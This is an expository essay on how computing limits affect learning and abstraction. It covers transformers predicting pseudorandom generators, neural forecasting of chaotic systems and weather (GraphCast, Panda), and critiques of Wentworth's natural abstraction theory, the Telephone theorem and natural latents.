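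Training became difficult as the state grew. At a modulus of 2²⁰, networks that started from random weights had reached only 4% accuracy on the 640th output when training ended after 75,000 steps. Starting from a network already trained on a smaller modulus removed most of the delay. For a modulus of 2¹⁸, mixing in some data from a smaller generator at the start was enough, and the best share was only 1%. Tao and Barkeshli think the smaller problem gives the network a useful way of representing the numbers, because the same groupings appear at every size. Changing the training data had a similar effect on parity, where adding intermediate steps made a hopeless problem learnable.

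None of this threatens the generators used in cryptography. NumPy, a widely used Python library, defaults to a permuted generator, but with a 128-bit state. If the ½√m rule continued to hold, a network would need about 9 × 10¹⁸ outputs to predict the next one, and a computer producing a billion a second would take nearly 300 years to generate them. An earlier algebraic attack on this generator needs only 64 outputs, but the attacker must know the multiplier, and the attack can take up to 20,000 hours of processor time. The generator's designers never intended it to resist such attacks.

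The transformers succeeded because single digits of a linear generator repeat long before the whole sequence does, and traces of these cycles seem to survive in the permuted versions. A cryptographically secure generator has no such pattern that an efficient observer can find. Tao and Barkeshli leave open whether transformers can come close to predicting secure generators. Even a method whose data requirement grew only as the square root of the number of states would be useless against a 256-bit seed, since it would need about 2¹²⁷ outputs.

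### Forecasting chaotic systems

The Lorenz system is a set of three equations, originally a simplified model of convection in the atmosphere. Its largest Lyapunov exponent, λ, is about 0.9, so a small error grows by a factor of e, or about 2.7, in about 1.1 units of time. This interval, 1/λ, is called the Lyapunov time, and a forecaster loses about 1.44 bits of precision in each one.

Finzi and colleagues trained a language model to predict the state of the system 30 Lyapunov times ahead. Both the starting state and the prediction had 10 bits of precision per coordinate. Over this period an error grows by a factor of about 10¹³, and 10 bits of precision are lost after about seven Lyapunov times. A second model predicted the same future states without seeing the starting state. The two models had almost the same loss and epiplexity, so the starting state was of practically no use. Still,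 points drawn from the model's distribution formed the butterfly and closely matched the system's true long-run distribution.

It is less clear which kind of limit this illustrates, because the paper's description fits two readings. If the simulation started from an exact state and the model was given only a rounded version, its input lacked the necessary precision. If the simulation started from the rounded state itself, the model had all the data it needed but could not carry out the computation. Either way, the model learned the part of the answer that doesn't depend on the starting point.

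Other networks are built to forecast chaotic systems that were not in their training data. Lai, Bao and Gilpin (2025), in *Panda*, started with 129 known chaotic systems, randomly altered their parameters, coupled pairs of them and kept the combinations that were still chaotic. This gave them about 20,000 new systems for training. The resulting model, also called Panda, has 21 million weights. They tested it on about 9,300 systems derived from 20 of the original ones, having excluded those 20 and everything derived from them from the training data. Given only past observations of each system, Panda forecast these systems more accurately than several general-purpose forecasting models, one of them with 200 million weights. It also did well on measured data from electronic circuits and the movements of a worm.

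Lai and colleagues used a main horizon of 128 time points for these forecasts, which covers a different number of Lyapunov times in different systems. *Predicting the Unpredictable* (2026) shows forecasts of an eight-variable version of Lorenz96, a chaotic system, over 300 steps, or 10 Lyapunov times. Errors grow about 22,000-fold over that period, so a forecast that is still accurate at the end must have begun with errors smaller than about one part in 22,000. Clean simulated data and an accurate model make that achievable, so forecasts that last for several Lyapunov times are consistent with chaos.

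Lai and colleagues distinguish between forecasting a system's "weather", its actual course, and its "climate", its long-run statistics. They designed Panda to forecast weather. A network can get the climate right long after it stops predicting the weather accurately, as in the Lorenz experiment, but this is not guaranteed. *Can Transformers predict system collapse in dynamical systems?* (2026) applied Panda to a model of a food chain. Panda predicted several cycles accurately, but its long forecasts could drift to a fixed point, where the populations stop changing.

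A likely reason is how forecasting models are usually trained. Beyond the prediction horizon, the forecast with the lowest expected squared error is the average of all the states the system might be in. For the Lorenz system, this average lies between the two wings of its butterfly-shaped attractor, where the system spends hardly any time. Training a network to minimise squared error at long range therefore pushes it towards predicting a single, untypical state. The language model in the Lorenz experiment avoided this problem because it predicted a probability distribution, and expected log loss is lowest when the whole distribution is right.

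Changing the training objective can fix the long-run behaviour. *ChaosNexus* (2025), which presents another model for unseen chaotic systems, adds a loss term that compares the distributions of predicted and true states. In its examples, forecasts from models trained without this term drift away from the region where the system moves, while forecasts from models trained with it keep the right shape. *A Minimal Interpretable Architecture for Zero-Shot Reconstruction of Dynamical Systems* (2026) compares ways of training a small model called DynaBase. Only training aimed at reproducing the system's dynamics gave the right long-term behaviour, including chaos where the real system was chaotic, but ordinary regression gave more accurate forecasts at intermediate horizons. By 300 steps the differences in accuracy had narrowed, because exponentially growing errors had spoiled all the forecasts.

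A model that predicts the trajectory more accurately can therefore reproduce the long-run statistics less accurately, so a score for one is weak evidence about the other. *Predicting the Unpredictable* measures both and reports that its method outperformed the competing methods on each.

### The two-week limit on weather forecasts

Meteorologists have long held that nobody can forecast the weather in detail more than about two weeks ahead. The figure goes back to a 1966 report by Charney and colleagues, who found that errors in an early model of the atmosphere doubled every five days. In 1969, Edward Lorenz argued that such a limit might be absolute.

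In the doubling map, every extra digit of precision buys one more step of forecast, so there is no final limit. Lorenz's argument was that the atmosphere is worse than this because small disturbances grow faster than large ones. For illustration, suppose that errors in medium-sized weather systems take seven days to spoil the forecast of the largest ones, that errors in systems half that size take three and a half days to spoil the medium-sized ones, and so on down. The total is

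7 + 3.5 + 1.75 + … = 14 days.

The forecast never reaches beyond two weeks, however precise the measurements, though later studies with more realistic models have extended this limit somewhat. One estimated that initial errors a tenth the size of today's would allow skillful forecasts about 15 days ahead outside the tropics. Others found that errors stopped growing after 17 days outside the tropics and after more than 20 days within them.

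Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, tested the limit of weather prediction with GraphCast, a neural network from Google DeepMind that predicts global weather in six-hour steps. They compared its forecasts with ERA5, a detailed reconstruction of past weather. Because GraphCast is a neural network, they could calculate how a small change to the starting state would affect the forecast error many days later. They used gradient descent to adjust the starting state, leaving the network unchanged, until the forecast matched the actual weather as closely as possible.

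They did this for 732 starting times, two for each day of 2020. The adjustments cut the squared error at ten days by 86% on average and by at least 77% in every case. For 61 of the starting times, they fitted periods of up to 32 days. At 15 days, these forecasts were about as accurate as ordinary GraphCast forecasts at five. They met a common standard for useful skill for 27.5 days, and some skill was still detectable at 33. The changes to the starting state were no larger than the usual errors in such data.

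Fits longer than about two weeks needed double-precision arithmetic, because single-precision numbers did not have enough digits. As in other chaotic systems, small errors in GraphCast grow quickly, doubling about once a day, so a change must be extremely precise to have the right effect a month later.

The adjustments relied on knowing what the weather turned out to be, so these were not forecasts in the usual sense. The experiment shows that GraphCast can stay close to the real weather for a month from some starting states. The adjusted values amount to 1.6% of the data in the 32-day period they were fitted to, so the method could not have stored the answer value by value. But Vonich and Hakim recognised that the changes might have improved the forecasts either by correcting errors in the estimated state of the atmosphere or by making up for errors in GraphCast.

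To separate the two, they gave the same adjusted states to Pangu-Weather, a neural network with a different design. A true correction to the state of the atmosphere should help any good model. At four days, the squared error fell by 62% in GraphCast but by only 21%, its best result, in Pangu-Weather. Part of this gap arises because Pangu-Weather cannot use some of the adjusted variables and needs the data on a finer grid. Even so, the gap suggests a large part of the improvement was specific to GraphCast.

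Vonich and Hakim published a more direct test in November 2026, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*. They kept the starting state fixed and adjusted the network instead, separately for each of 36 starting times in 2017. They then adjusted both the network and the starting state.

| What they adjusted | Reduction in GraphCast's error over ten days |
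|---|---|
| The starting state | 79% |
| The network | 76% |
| Both | 80% |
| The network, with a new adjustment for each day | 87% |

The first three results are almost the same, so the size of the improvement does not show whether the original fault was in the data or the model. Adjusting only about 90,000 of GraphCast's weights, a quarter of one per cent of the total, reduced the error at day ten by about as much as adjusting the starting state did.

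Vonich and Hakim then used Pangu-Weather as a check during the fitting. The procedure changed the starting state only if this improved both models' forecasts, and otherwise could change only GraphCast. On their own, the new starting states reduced GraphCast's error in a standard measure of upper-air pressure by 31%, compared with 79% without the check. In Pangu-Weather, the reduction rose from 14% to 21%. Combining the new starting states with the changes to GraphCast reduced GraphCast's error by 75%.

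On this evidence, better initial data might account for a reduction of about 20% to 30% in that measure. This estimate is uncertain because both models could share the same faults or be reproducing biases in ERA5. The remaining improvement is hard to attribute to a better model. When the researchers applied the changes to GraphCast without the matching starting states, the forecasts improved by 7% on the first day but were 9% worse by the fifth. The changes may correct faults that matter only in particular weather situations, or they may just fit the known outcome.

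Vonich and Hakim now say the new results cast doubt on their earlier view that the 30-day forecasts showed the atmosphere to be predictable for longer than people had thought. GraphCast's forecasts did have skill for a month, but it is still unknown how much of that skill reflects information that was present in the atmosphere at the start. No one has found a way to identify starting states that produce such forecasts before the weather has happened.

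## Does the theory of information at a distance survive limits on computing?

Chan, Lang and Jenner raised computing limits as an objection to the theory in their 2023 review. The theory's results all use Shannon's measures, which ignore how information is encoded. Their example is a one-way permutation f. If X is a random string of n bits, the mutual information between X and f(X) is n bits, the highest possible value, but nobody who has f(X) can feasibly work out X.

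This is a problem for the claim that different learners converge on the same abstractions. Suppose one learner summarises a system by T and another by f(T). Each summary determines the other, so if one is a minimal sufficient statistic, both are. The two summaries contain the same information, yet the first learner cannot use the second's. Chan, Lang and Jenner took the intuitive claim to be that the learners' abstractions will be recognisably the same and fairly easy to translate, and they doubted that information theory alone could state it. They thought the existing results might mostly carry over to a version of information theory with computing limits, but that this could take a lot of further work and important changes.

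The objection matters little for a small summary like a gear's rotation speed. At a precision of one part in a million, anyone can undo f by trying all million possible speeds. Trying every value is infeasible for a summary of a few hundred bits, and some of Wentworth's examples are far larger, such as the DNA sequence typical of a kind of tree.

Wentworth agreed with the objection and replied that he had spent the past month working mainly on how abstractions are encoded. He had nearly made the same point earlier, when writing about chaos. He noted that a pseudorandom generator lets a few unknown bits "wipe out the information" in others, meaning that no polynomial-time computation can recover it. He expected most random discrete systems to behave like chaotic ones, conserving a few quantities and hiding the rest in pseudorandom noise.

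Under the Telephone theorem, information that is present but too hard to extract is not lost. In a reversible system without noise, the mutual information between the first state and any later one never falls, so the summary the theorem describes is the entire microscopic state. Limits on computing could threaten the theory, but they could also help it, because the summary might shrink to the few conserved quantities if information also counted as lost once no observer could recover it quickly.

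### Usable information can rise along a chain

An obvious repair is to replace mutual information in the theorem with the V-information of Xu and colleagues. There seems to be no published proof of this version, so the analysis below examines where the original proof still holds and where it fails. The relevant quantity is I_V(Xₜ→X₀), which measures how much message t improves a bounded observer's prediction of the start.

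The original proof begins with the fact that information about the start never increases along the chain, but usable information can increase for a weak observer. Let M be a fair bit, which the first relay passes on unchanged. The second relay tosses a fair coin A and sends two bits, A and A ⊕ M. The third relay takes the exclusive-or of these bits, which is M, and sends it. M is always sent with a 0 beside it so that every message has two bits.

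| Message | Contents | Mutual information with M | V-information for a linear observer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | M, 0 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Second | A, A ⊕ M | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Third | M, 0 | 1 bit | 1 bit |

The linear observer uses logistic regression, which cannot compute an exclusive-or. If later relays keep splitting and recombining the bit, the V-information alternates between 1 and 0 without approaching a limit.

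One commenter on *The Telephone Theorem* objected that in real communication, information often disappears and comes back. A listener who misses a remark can ask about it a week later, and someone can have an insight, forget it, rediscover it and put it in a book. In Shannon's theory, a message that comes back must have been present in every layer in between, perhaps in the speaker's memory, but for an observer with limited computing power it can disappear and return.

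As with any other processing, usable information cannot rise if the observer could do each relay's work themselves. This holds even when the relays are noisy. Write the next message as r(Xₜ, N), where N is the relay's own noise and is independent of everything earlier. Suppose some predictor in V does well on the next message. An observer who has only Xₜ can pick a fixed value for the noise, compute what the relay would then have sent, and give the result to that predictor. Averaged over all noise values, the loss is exactly what the predictor would incur on the real message, so at least one fixed value must do as well or better. If V contains every predictor built in this way, then

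H_V(X₀|Xₜ) ≤ H_V(X₀|Xₜ₊₁),

and usable information about the start can only fall or stay level.

The linear observer breaks this closure condition because the third relay computes an exclusive-or. Polynomial-time observers satisfy it whenever each relay is efficient, which covers any physical process that an ordinary computer can simulate quickly. A relay containing a large quantum computer might be an exception. It could receive the product of two large primes and send on the primes, giving an observer with an ordinary computer information they could not have extracted from the product.

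The condition also fails for an observer with a fixed time limit, because simulating a relay takes time. Suppose an observer at the far end of the chain has a minute to make a prediction, and simulating each relay takes a second. Someone a thousand relays nearer the start might need 1,060 seconds to predict as well. Finzi and colleagues' inequality for reversible processing similarly adds the processing time to the observer's time limit.

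### From a limit to a constraint

With the closure condition in place, usable information approaches a limit, just as mutual information does. The original proof then uses the chain rule to turn a small remaining loss into a statement about what the earlier message could still add:

I(X₀;Xₜ) − I(X₀;Xₜ₊ₖ) = I(X₀;Xₜ|Xₜ₊ₖ).

Bounded measures have no such rule in general, as the examples of the seed and half B show. The equation also fails for the linear observer. If Xₜ is the split message and Xₜ₊ₖ the recombined one, the left-hand side is 0 − 1 = −1 bit, but the right-hand side is 0 because an observer who already has M gains nothing from the split version.

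The equation holds again under the closure condition if that condition also covers predictors that see two messages at once. The right-hand side is then the drop in the best achievable loss when an observer who has the later message also sees the earlier one. An observer with the earlier message can simulate the later one, so seeing both is no better than seeing the earlier one alone, and the two sides are equal.

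But when the value on the right is the V-information counterpart of conditional mutual information, a value close to zero implies only that no predictor in V gains much from the earlier message. It doesn't imply that ideal reasoners at the two positions have nearly the same beliefs about the start, as conditional mutual information close to zero would.

Part of the original conclusion still holds if V also contains the average of any two of its predictors. Suppose the best predictors at the two positions have almost the same loss but often disagree about the true start, with one giving it 80% and the other 20%. Their losses are 0.32 and 2.32 bits, or 1.32 on average. A predictor that averaged their probabilities would give 50% and lose 1 bit. If such disagreements were common, the averaged predictor would beat the best predictor in V, which is impossible. Bounded observers far along the chain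 must therefore nearly agree on the probability of the true start.

The Telephone theorem guarantees agreement on the whole posterior, which makes the surviving information a deterministic constraint. In a reversible system, only one starting state is compatible with each message. Bounded observers could agree about that state and still disagree about all the others, which they can't rule out. The claim that deterministic constraints carry whatever information survives therefore needs a further argument.

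Another difficulty remains even when the predictions agree completely. An ideal reasoner who knows the probability of every possible start can work out the probability of anything that depends on it, but a bounded observer's best prediction of the start may not be enough to do this. Suppose the first relay applies a one-way permutation f that hides nearly everything about X₀, and later relays copy the result exactly. A bounded observer can infer almost nothing about X₀ from any message, so their predictions of it immediately settle near a uniform distribution. Yet every message contains f(X₀) in full, and the observer can use it to predict any distant event that depends on f(X₀). A version of the theorem that covered only predictions of X₀ would wrongly imply that almost no usable information had survived.

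### Finite distances and intractable distributions

Chan, Lang and Jenner also objected that the theorem describes an infinite limit, whereas useful abstractions exist at finite distances. They thought finite distances raise different questions, such as whether levels of abstraction are clearly separate or shade gradually into one another. Wentworth agreed with this criticism too, and said the finite case had turned out harder than he expected.

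Limits on computing make the finite case matter more. Suppose each relay in a chain encrypts a random million-bit message with a stream cipher, using a new 256-bit key, and then erases the key. Each relay can destroy at most 256 bits of information about the original, so after t relays at least

1,000,000 − 256t

bits are left. That is 744,000 bits after a thousand relays, and the bound stays above zero until relay 3,907. For a fast observer who sees only the messages, the usable information drops to about zero at the first relay. Very far along the chain, the two measures should agree that nothing gets through. For thousands of relays before that, they disagree almost completely.

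The exact distributions in the theorem are, in general, infeasible to compute. Wentworth pointed out that calculating how one part of a large network of variables depends on a distant part is #P-complete in general, which puts it in a class of counting problems at least as hard as any in NP. The answer can also be too large to write down. Wentworth gives the example of predicting the states of some small patches of wood in a chair from the states of patches elsewhere in it. If there are 20 patches in total and each has ten possible states, the full table has 10²⁰ entries.

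Looking for a tractable method, Wentworth first tried linear approximations, which had worked in simple systems but failed in chaotic ones. Trajectories in a chaotic system leave any small region and eventually return close to where they started, and an approximation that holds only inside the region cannot show what happens while they are outside it. So he could not tell from local approximations which information chaos would wipe out.

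He still expected compact representations to exist, because people use abstractions every day without exponentially large brains. The Telephone theorem appealed to him partly because it reduces the search to deterministic constraints. Finding one means solving equations or optimising, which is often much easier than adding up probabilities over every possible state of the noise.

But a constraint can also be infeasible to find. The disks in Lisbon and Osaka satisfy a perfect constraint, because the same seed produced both halves, but no fast observer can find that seed. Hidden parities pose a milder version of this problem for standard training methods. A theory of abstractions as constraints therefore also needs to specify which constraints a learner could discover.

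### What a bounded version would have to define

In place of a single limit, a bounded theory would need a function of two things, the distance d and the predictive family V:

U(d,V) = I_V(X_d→X₀).

For a fixed observer, one could plot this against distance. Information about individual atoms in a gear would disappear within a tiny distance, while information about the gear's rotation might stay nearly constant for metres before disappearing too. Long flat stretches separated by steep drops would be evidence for separate levels of abstraction, and a steady decline would be evidence against them. The experiment with Moving-MNIST videos measured one such curve, for a single network and distances of up to nineteen frames.

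If V includes every program that can assign probabilities quickly, a one-way permutation f hides no information about its input. Given y = f(x), a program can quickly check any candidate string, assigning it probability 1 if f maps it to y and 0 otherwise. The true x always gets probability 1, so the program's loss is zero, but the program is no help in finding x. Finzi and colleagues avoid this by requiring that a model in V can also quickly generate random strings from its distribution. A program that could do that here would invert f.

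Polynomial time describes how running time grows with the size of the input, but the Telephone theorem keeps the messages at a fixed size while the chain gets longer. For messages of exactly 1,000 bits, a program that looks up its answer in a table of all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible messages counts as constant-time, so a polynomial-time limit excludes nothing. A version of the theorem with limits on computing would have to either let the messages and the chain grow together or set a concrete limit on the number of steps and the length of the program. In the first case, the answer might depend on how fast each one grows.

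The choice of what to predict also matters, as the permuted message showed. For an observer with limited time, a chain can add apparent information. If a relay stretched a 256-bit seed into a million pseudorandom bits, the output would appear to that observer to contain far more information than the seed, and U(d,V) for the seed alone would not show this increase.

Wentworth has described information at a distance as more a property of the universe than of the observer. He compares it to conservation of energy, which aliens would have to respect even if their physics textbooks were very different from ours, and he expects the same of abstractions. U(d,V) conflicts with this view because it depends explicitly on the observer, through V. His view could still hold if most realistic choices of V gave similar curves, but that would be an additional empirical claim.

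### Natural latents

Wentworth's more recent work replaces the Telephone theorem's chain with a condition on two or more parts of the world. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observable things, X₁ and X₂. Each agent explains the connection between them with a hidden, or "latent", variable. Alice wants a guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent he has chosen. Her latent Λ is natural if it satisfies two conditions:

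- Mediation: given Λ, X₁ and X₂ are independent.
- Redundancy: X₁ alone determines Λ, and so does X₂ alone.

The temperature of a gas at equilibrium approximately satisfies both conditions for two well-separated chunks of the gas. Either chunk gives a precise estimate of the temperature, and once the temperature is known, the motion of the molecules in one chunk gives almost no further information about the other.

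The central theorem is that any latent that satisfies mediation determines any latent that satisfies redundancy. Whatever X₁ and X₂ have in common must pass through the mediator, and a redundant latent is something they have in common. So if Alice's latent is natural and Bob's accounts for everything that connects X₁ and X₂, Bob's latent determines Alice's. Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse, that only a natural latent gives Alice this guarantee.

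The theorem tolerates small errors, which makes it better suited to finite distances. In one example, Wentworth and Lorell run a Markov chain for a fixed number of steps, long enough that part of the state becomes nearly independent of its starting value while another part almost certainly stays the same. The unchanged part is an approximate natural latent between the first and last states. The approximation improves with distance in the chain of relays that copy one bit exactly and flip another 10% of the time. After one relay, the copied bit leaves out 0.53 bits of the information the two messages share, and after ten it leaves out 0.008 bits.

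These conditions don't limit computing, because independence, determination and the size of an error depend only on probabilities. The paper claims translatability only "in principle". In the example of the two disks, X₁ is half A, in Lisbon, and X₂ is half B, in Osaka. The seed satisfies both conditions exactly, because each half determines it and neither half has any uncertainty left once it is fixed. Half A is also a natural latent, and so is half B. An agent who uses A and an agent who uses B therefore have equivalent concepts according to the theorem, but neither could translate the other's concept within the lifetime of the universe.

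The post that announced the paper, also titled *Natural Latents*, originally relied on a proof that the paper's simpler setting lost no generality. According to an update, that proof had a fatal flaw and the problem is still open. This gap is separate from the question of computing limits.

*A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar* extends natural latents to Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string. A Solomonoff inductor is an idealised reasoner that considers every possible program and favours short ones. In the post's example, the customer and the bartender are both Solomonoff inductors. The customer points at an unfamiliar drink and asks for "one of those", and the bartender serves the right kind. The post explains this by supposing that each has compressed their observations of drinks into one description of the kind of drink and separate details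 for each glass. If both have found a natural latent, a short program translates one reasoner's description of the kind into the other's.

A short program can still take a very long time to run. "Try every seed until the output matches half A" is a short program. The proof also depends on a rule that fails for fast observers if cryptography works. It expands the complexity of a pair of strings in both orders,

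K(X) + K(Y|X) ≈ K(Y) + K(X|Y),

and cancels terms, ignoring differences of logarithmic size. Longpré and Mocas, and later Longpré and Watanabe, showed in the 1990s that if this symmetry holds for programs with a time limit, one-way functions cannot exist. For a version of the measure that allows randomness, the connection runs both ways: one-way functions exist exactly when the symmetry fails for many pairs that an efficient process can generate. Anyone who believes in one-way functions would therefore need a different proof for a time-bounded version of the theorem. One reader of the post asked whether its results would carry over to an efficiently computable counterpart of Kolmogorov complexity that the reader had devised, but had not yet published.

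In the version based on probabilities, translation is fast if we also assume that Bob's model can quickly generate a realistic X₁ from his latent and that Alice can quickly compute her latent from X₁. A translator can then generate an X₁ from Bob's latent and compute Alice's latent from it. By the theorem, Bob's latent determines Alice's, so every X₁ his model could generate gives the same answer.

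An example in the paper shows how this would work with approximate latents. Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and later does the same with another 1,000 flips. If every bias is equally likely beforehand, the bias determines the first result to within about 0.12 bits. Someone who knows the bias but not the flips can simulate 1,000 flips and take the majority, which will match Carol's first result at least 92% of the time.

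These assumptions also exclude the original counterexample. If Bob's latent were f(T) and Alice could quickly read T off X₁, a fast model that generated X₁ from f(T) would give a fast way to invert f. Bob could have such a model only if he held some secret key to f, and a translator who could run the model could use that key too. The disks don't meet the assumptions in either direction, because nobody can quickly read the seed off half A, and an agent with only half A cannot generate half B.

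The assumptions are hard to meet in practice. Many learners can recognise something but cannot generate a realistic example of it, and a translator needs access to Bob's model as well as his latent. For such learners, the theorem guarantees that a translation exists but gives no reason to expect a fast one.

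## Do learners of different capacity arrive at the same abstractions?

Wentworth and Lorell's theorem about natural latents applies to two agents who make the same predictions. A small network and a large one trained on the same data usually make different predictions, and so do a mouse and a person. According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, each pair should still come to use many of the same summaries. Wentworth thinks this is because the world makes only certain summaries useful. Critics think learners agree only to the extent that they resemble one another. A third view is that the theory first needs an account of what learners can learn with limited data and computing power.

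### The case for the world

Wentworth's comparison with conservation of energy rests on the point that a true prediction stays true however anyone writes it down. Wherever human physics works, an alien physics must either agree with it or make wrong predictions. Aliens would also face some of the same limits as we do, because influences travel locally for them too.

In *Natural abstractions are observer-dependent*, Soto (2024) asked Wentworth whether pressure is a useful abstraction only because people care about large-scale patterns. Someone who cared about the position of one gas molecule might have no use for it. Wentworth answered that no other summary would serve this person better. Because of chaos, predicting where the molecule will be much later would take far more precise measurements than anyone can make. Pressure, temperature and volume already contain everything in the available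 measurements that helps predict its position. If the person wanted only the tenth binary digit of the position, even those three wouldn't help, and the best summary would be empty.

Soto replied that this argument depends on what the person can measure. An observer with different senses starts from different data, so a different summary may be best. Wentworth agreed, but argued that the difference matters less as agents become more capable. In some board games, players learn how to win only late in the game, so until then they do best to collect generally useful resources and information. An agent with goals like this has reason to learn many abstractions, and to build instruments to detect what it cannot sense. People cannot see infrared light, for example, but they have built thermal cameras and can understand the images. Soto found this reasonable and wanted quantitative arguments for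 it.

An instrument supplies missing data, but it doesn't help an observer who has the data and lacks a feasible way to process them, like the observer in Lisbon. Wentworth's reply therefore works better for differences in senses than for differences in computing power. The hard cases are patterns that only some learners have the computing power to extract.

### The case for the observer

*Abstractions are not Natural* argues that two systems can be expected to form the same abstractions only if they have similar senses, environments, constraints and goals. A system with a black-and-white camera will not form the concept "blue", and a tarantula will not form the concept "Bulgaria" even if it is taught Bulgarian history. If the natural abstraction hypothesis excludes every such case, it nearly reduces to the claim that identical systems form identical abstractions.

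The post's clearest example is a game on a grid of 6 × 6 pixels, which start out black or white at random. The player moves a cursor around the grid and can flip the pixel under it. After a million moves, the player scores a point for each black pixel in the top half and each white pixel in the bottom half. A program with plenty of memory can store a separate instruction for every position and colour, 72 in all. A program that is kept short can divide the grid into a top half and a bottom half, and needs only four instructions. Both play perfectly, but only the short program uses the abstraction. If the scoring instead rewards a white border around a black square, a short program will distinguish the border from the middle rather than the top from the bottom.

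So the categories a learner uses can depend on its memory and its goals. The game is weaker evidence about information at a distance, because no pixel in a random grid reveals anything about another. An abstraction in Wentworth's sense therefore has nothing to summarise until someone has played. After play, the top corner pixels are black under the first scoring rule and white under the second, so a visitor who knew both rules could work out the other 35 pixels from either top corner, whatever the visitor's own goals.

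In the comments, Wentworth accepted that agents need mostly the same environment to converge on the same abstractions. He thinks agents with different senses still converge, but at a higher level of capability. If agents with different goals or constraints failed to converge, he would count that as evidence against the hypothesis, provided that their goals reward general-purpose capabilities and the agents have those capabilities. He expects each environment to have a discrete set of natural abstractions. A highly capable agent can use nearly all of them, and a weaker one uses some. Other abstractions are possible but take more resources to use.

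One testable claim about learners of different capacity is that a small learner's abstractions should be among those that a large learner has or can easily pick up. Testing it requires a measure of capability that doesn't depend on which abstractions a learner has. Otherwise, a defender of the claim could dismiss any learner that fails to converge as not capable enough.

*Abstractions are not Natural* considers two ways to weaken the hypothesis. The first, suggested by Alex Altair, is that small changes in an agent's goals might change its abstractions only slightly, and that a large change in abstractions might require exponentially different goals. The post reports no known work on this. The second is to keep the claim that the world has an objective set of abstractions but drop the claim that most minds will find it. Similarly, general relativity may be the correct account of gravity even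 though most minds never learn it.

### What the theory leaves out about learning

Vanessa Kosoy, who leads a group working on learning theory for AI alignment, made the third criticism in a comment on Chan, Lang and Jenner's review. She wrote that if the claim is that all minds learn the same abstractions, the theory has to cover the process of learning, including which abstractions a learner can acquire from a limited number of examples and with a limited amount of computation.

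Hidden parities are a good argument for this view because a small network can represent the parity rule, but standard training is very unlikely to find it. A theory that describes only the joint probabilities of the variables cannot predict that failure.

Wentworth had faced a similar demand on an earlier post, which proposed a "pragmascope", an instrument for measuring the natural abstractions in a system. A commenter asked him to prove that learners can acquire hierarchies of abstractions from few examples, and that they would need more without the specific ingredients of his formalism. Wentworth replied that this was the wrong question, because many minds may ignore a set of hypotheses that is easy to learn, and may converge on part of a set that is hard to learn as a whole. He wanted to know whether abstraction in his sense is useful to a wide variety of minds, whatever their goals. The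 commenter could not see how to state that question rigorously for any particular learning algorithm.

Wentworth is right that two learners won't necessarily converge on something just because it is easy to learn. But they cannot converge on something that neither can learn, so a complete theory of convergence must explain what is learnable.

Kosoy also sketched a theorem that might help show that learners of different capacity arrive at the same abstractions. Two agents form increasingly detailed beliefs as they gain time or computing resources, one passing through Ψ₀, Ψ₁, Ψ₂, … and the other through Φ₀, Φ₁, Φ₂, …. Kosoy conjectures that for every Ψᵢ some Φⱼ is at least as detailed, after allowing for a finite number of observations, and vice versa. A weaker learner would then lag behind a stronger one without permanently disagreeing with it. Kosoy expects this of agents that have similar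 information and model themselves as part of the physical universe, but not of agents that treat their own point of view as special, because their different positions would bias them differently.

The theorem would cover only what the agents believe about the world, and Kosoy doubts that this is enough for natural abstractions. Two agents could hold equivalent beliefs in forms that neither can translate into the other's, as in the objection about one-way permutations. She suggests that efficient learning may require beliefs with a particular compact structure, built from reusable parts. Wentworth's networks of variables are a candidate, though she thinks the right structure is probably somewhat different.

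Another proposal is to define "natural" as an average over learners. *Reply To* suggests weighting each learning algorithm by how efficiently it learns about our universe, in terms of data, time and memory. Soto considered a similar average over observers and noted that it would be of little use if their abstractions were very different. We would therefore still need evidence of how much learners agree.

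### Gliders and brute force

The Game of Life, invented by the mathematician John Conway, is a cellular automaton on a two-dimensional grid. A live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours, and a dead cell comes to life if it has exactly three. These rules produce recognisable objects, including still blocks, oscillators and "guns" that emit smaller patterns. The best known is the glider, a pattern of five live cells that moves one cell diagonally every four steps.

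Finzi and colleagues use the game to explain why a limited learner might have more to learn than a powerful one. On a grid of 1,000 × 1,000 cells, running the rules for 1,000 steps takes a billion cell updates. An observer without enough computing power for that can still predict that an undisturbed glider will end up 250 cells further along its diagonal. To predict more of the grid, this observer must also recognise the other kinds of object and know what happens when they collide. A program that does this runs much faster than a full simulation but is much longer than the rules.

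Their definition of emergence compares two observers with time limits T₁ and T₂, where T₁ becomes a vanishing fraction of T₂ as the grid grows. Let X be the starting grid and Φ one step of the rules, and write S_T(Y|X) for the epiplexity, or learned structure, in predicting Y from X. The system is emergent if the difference

S_T₁(Φ(X)|X) − S_T₂(Φ(X)|X)

stays bounded, while for some number of steps k, which may depend on the size of the grid,

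S_T₁(Φᵏ(X)|X) − S_T₂(Φᵏ(X)|X)

grows without limit. Both observers learn about equally much to predict one step, but the weaker one has to learn ever more to predict many. Finzi and colleagues expect the Game of Life to qualify, because larger grids have room for more kinds of object. They have not proved it.

The researchers' evidence that emergent systems exist comes from the 64-step experiment with rule 54. Networks that predicted the final row directly learned more structure as their computing budget rose, which the researchers attribute to the networks recognising more patterns and collisions. The amount of structure learned fell abruptly only when the budget was large enough for networks that wrote out the intermediate rows to outperform them, probably by applying the rule itself.

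This result counts against a simple version of Wentworth's claim. A network that applies the rule step by step doesn't need the patterns that the weaker networks relied on, so its abstractions for this task need not include theirs. A defender can reply that every simulator has a limit, and that the stronger network will also need those patterns if the row is long enough or the forecast reaches far enough ahead. No learner can simulate every molecule of gas in a room, so even the most powerful one depends on quantities like pressure.

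Finzi and colleagues consider the drop uncommon. They expect more computing to reveal more structure in natural data, and they estimate the rate from published measurements of how language models improve with size. While the computing budget is small relative to the dataset, epiplexity grows roughly as the 0.19th power of the budget, so ten times the computing yields about 55% more structure. For a dataset of fixed size, epiplexity eventually levels off.

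These figures measure only how many bits a learner stores, not their content. A larger model with 55% more structure might contain everything the smaller one learned, or it might have replaced much of it. Two networks could also store different catalogues of rule 54's patterns that are equally long. Testing for convergence would require comparing what the learners have stored.

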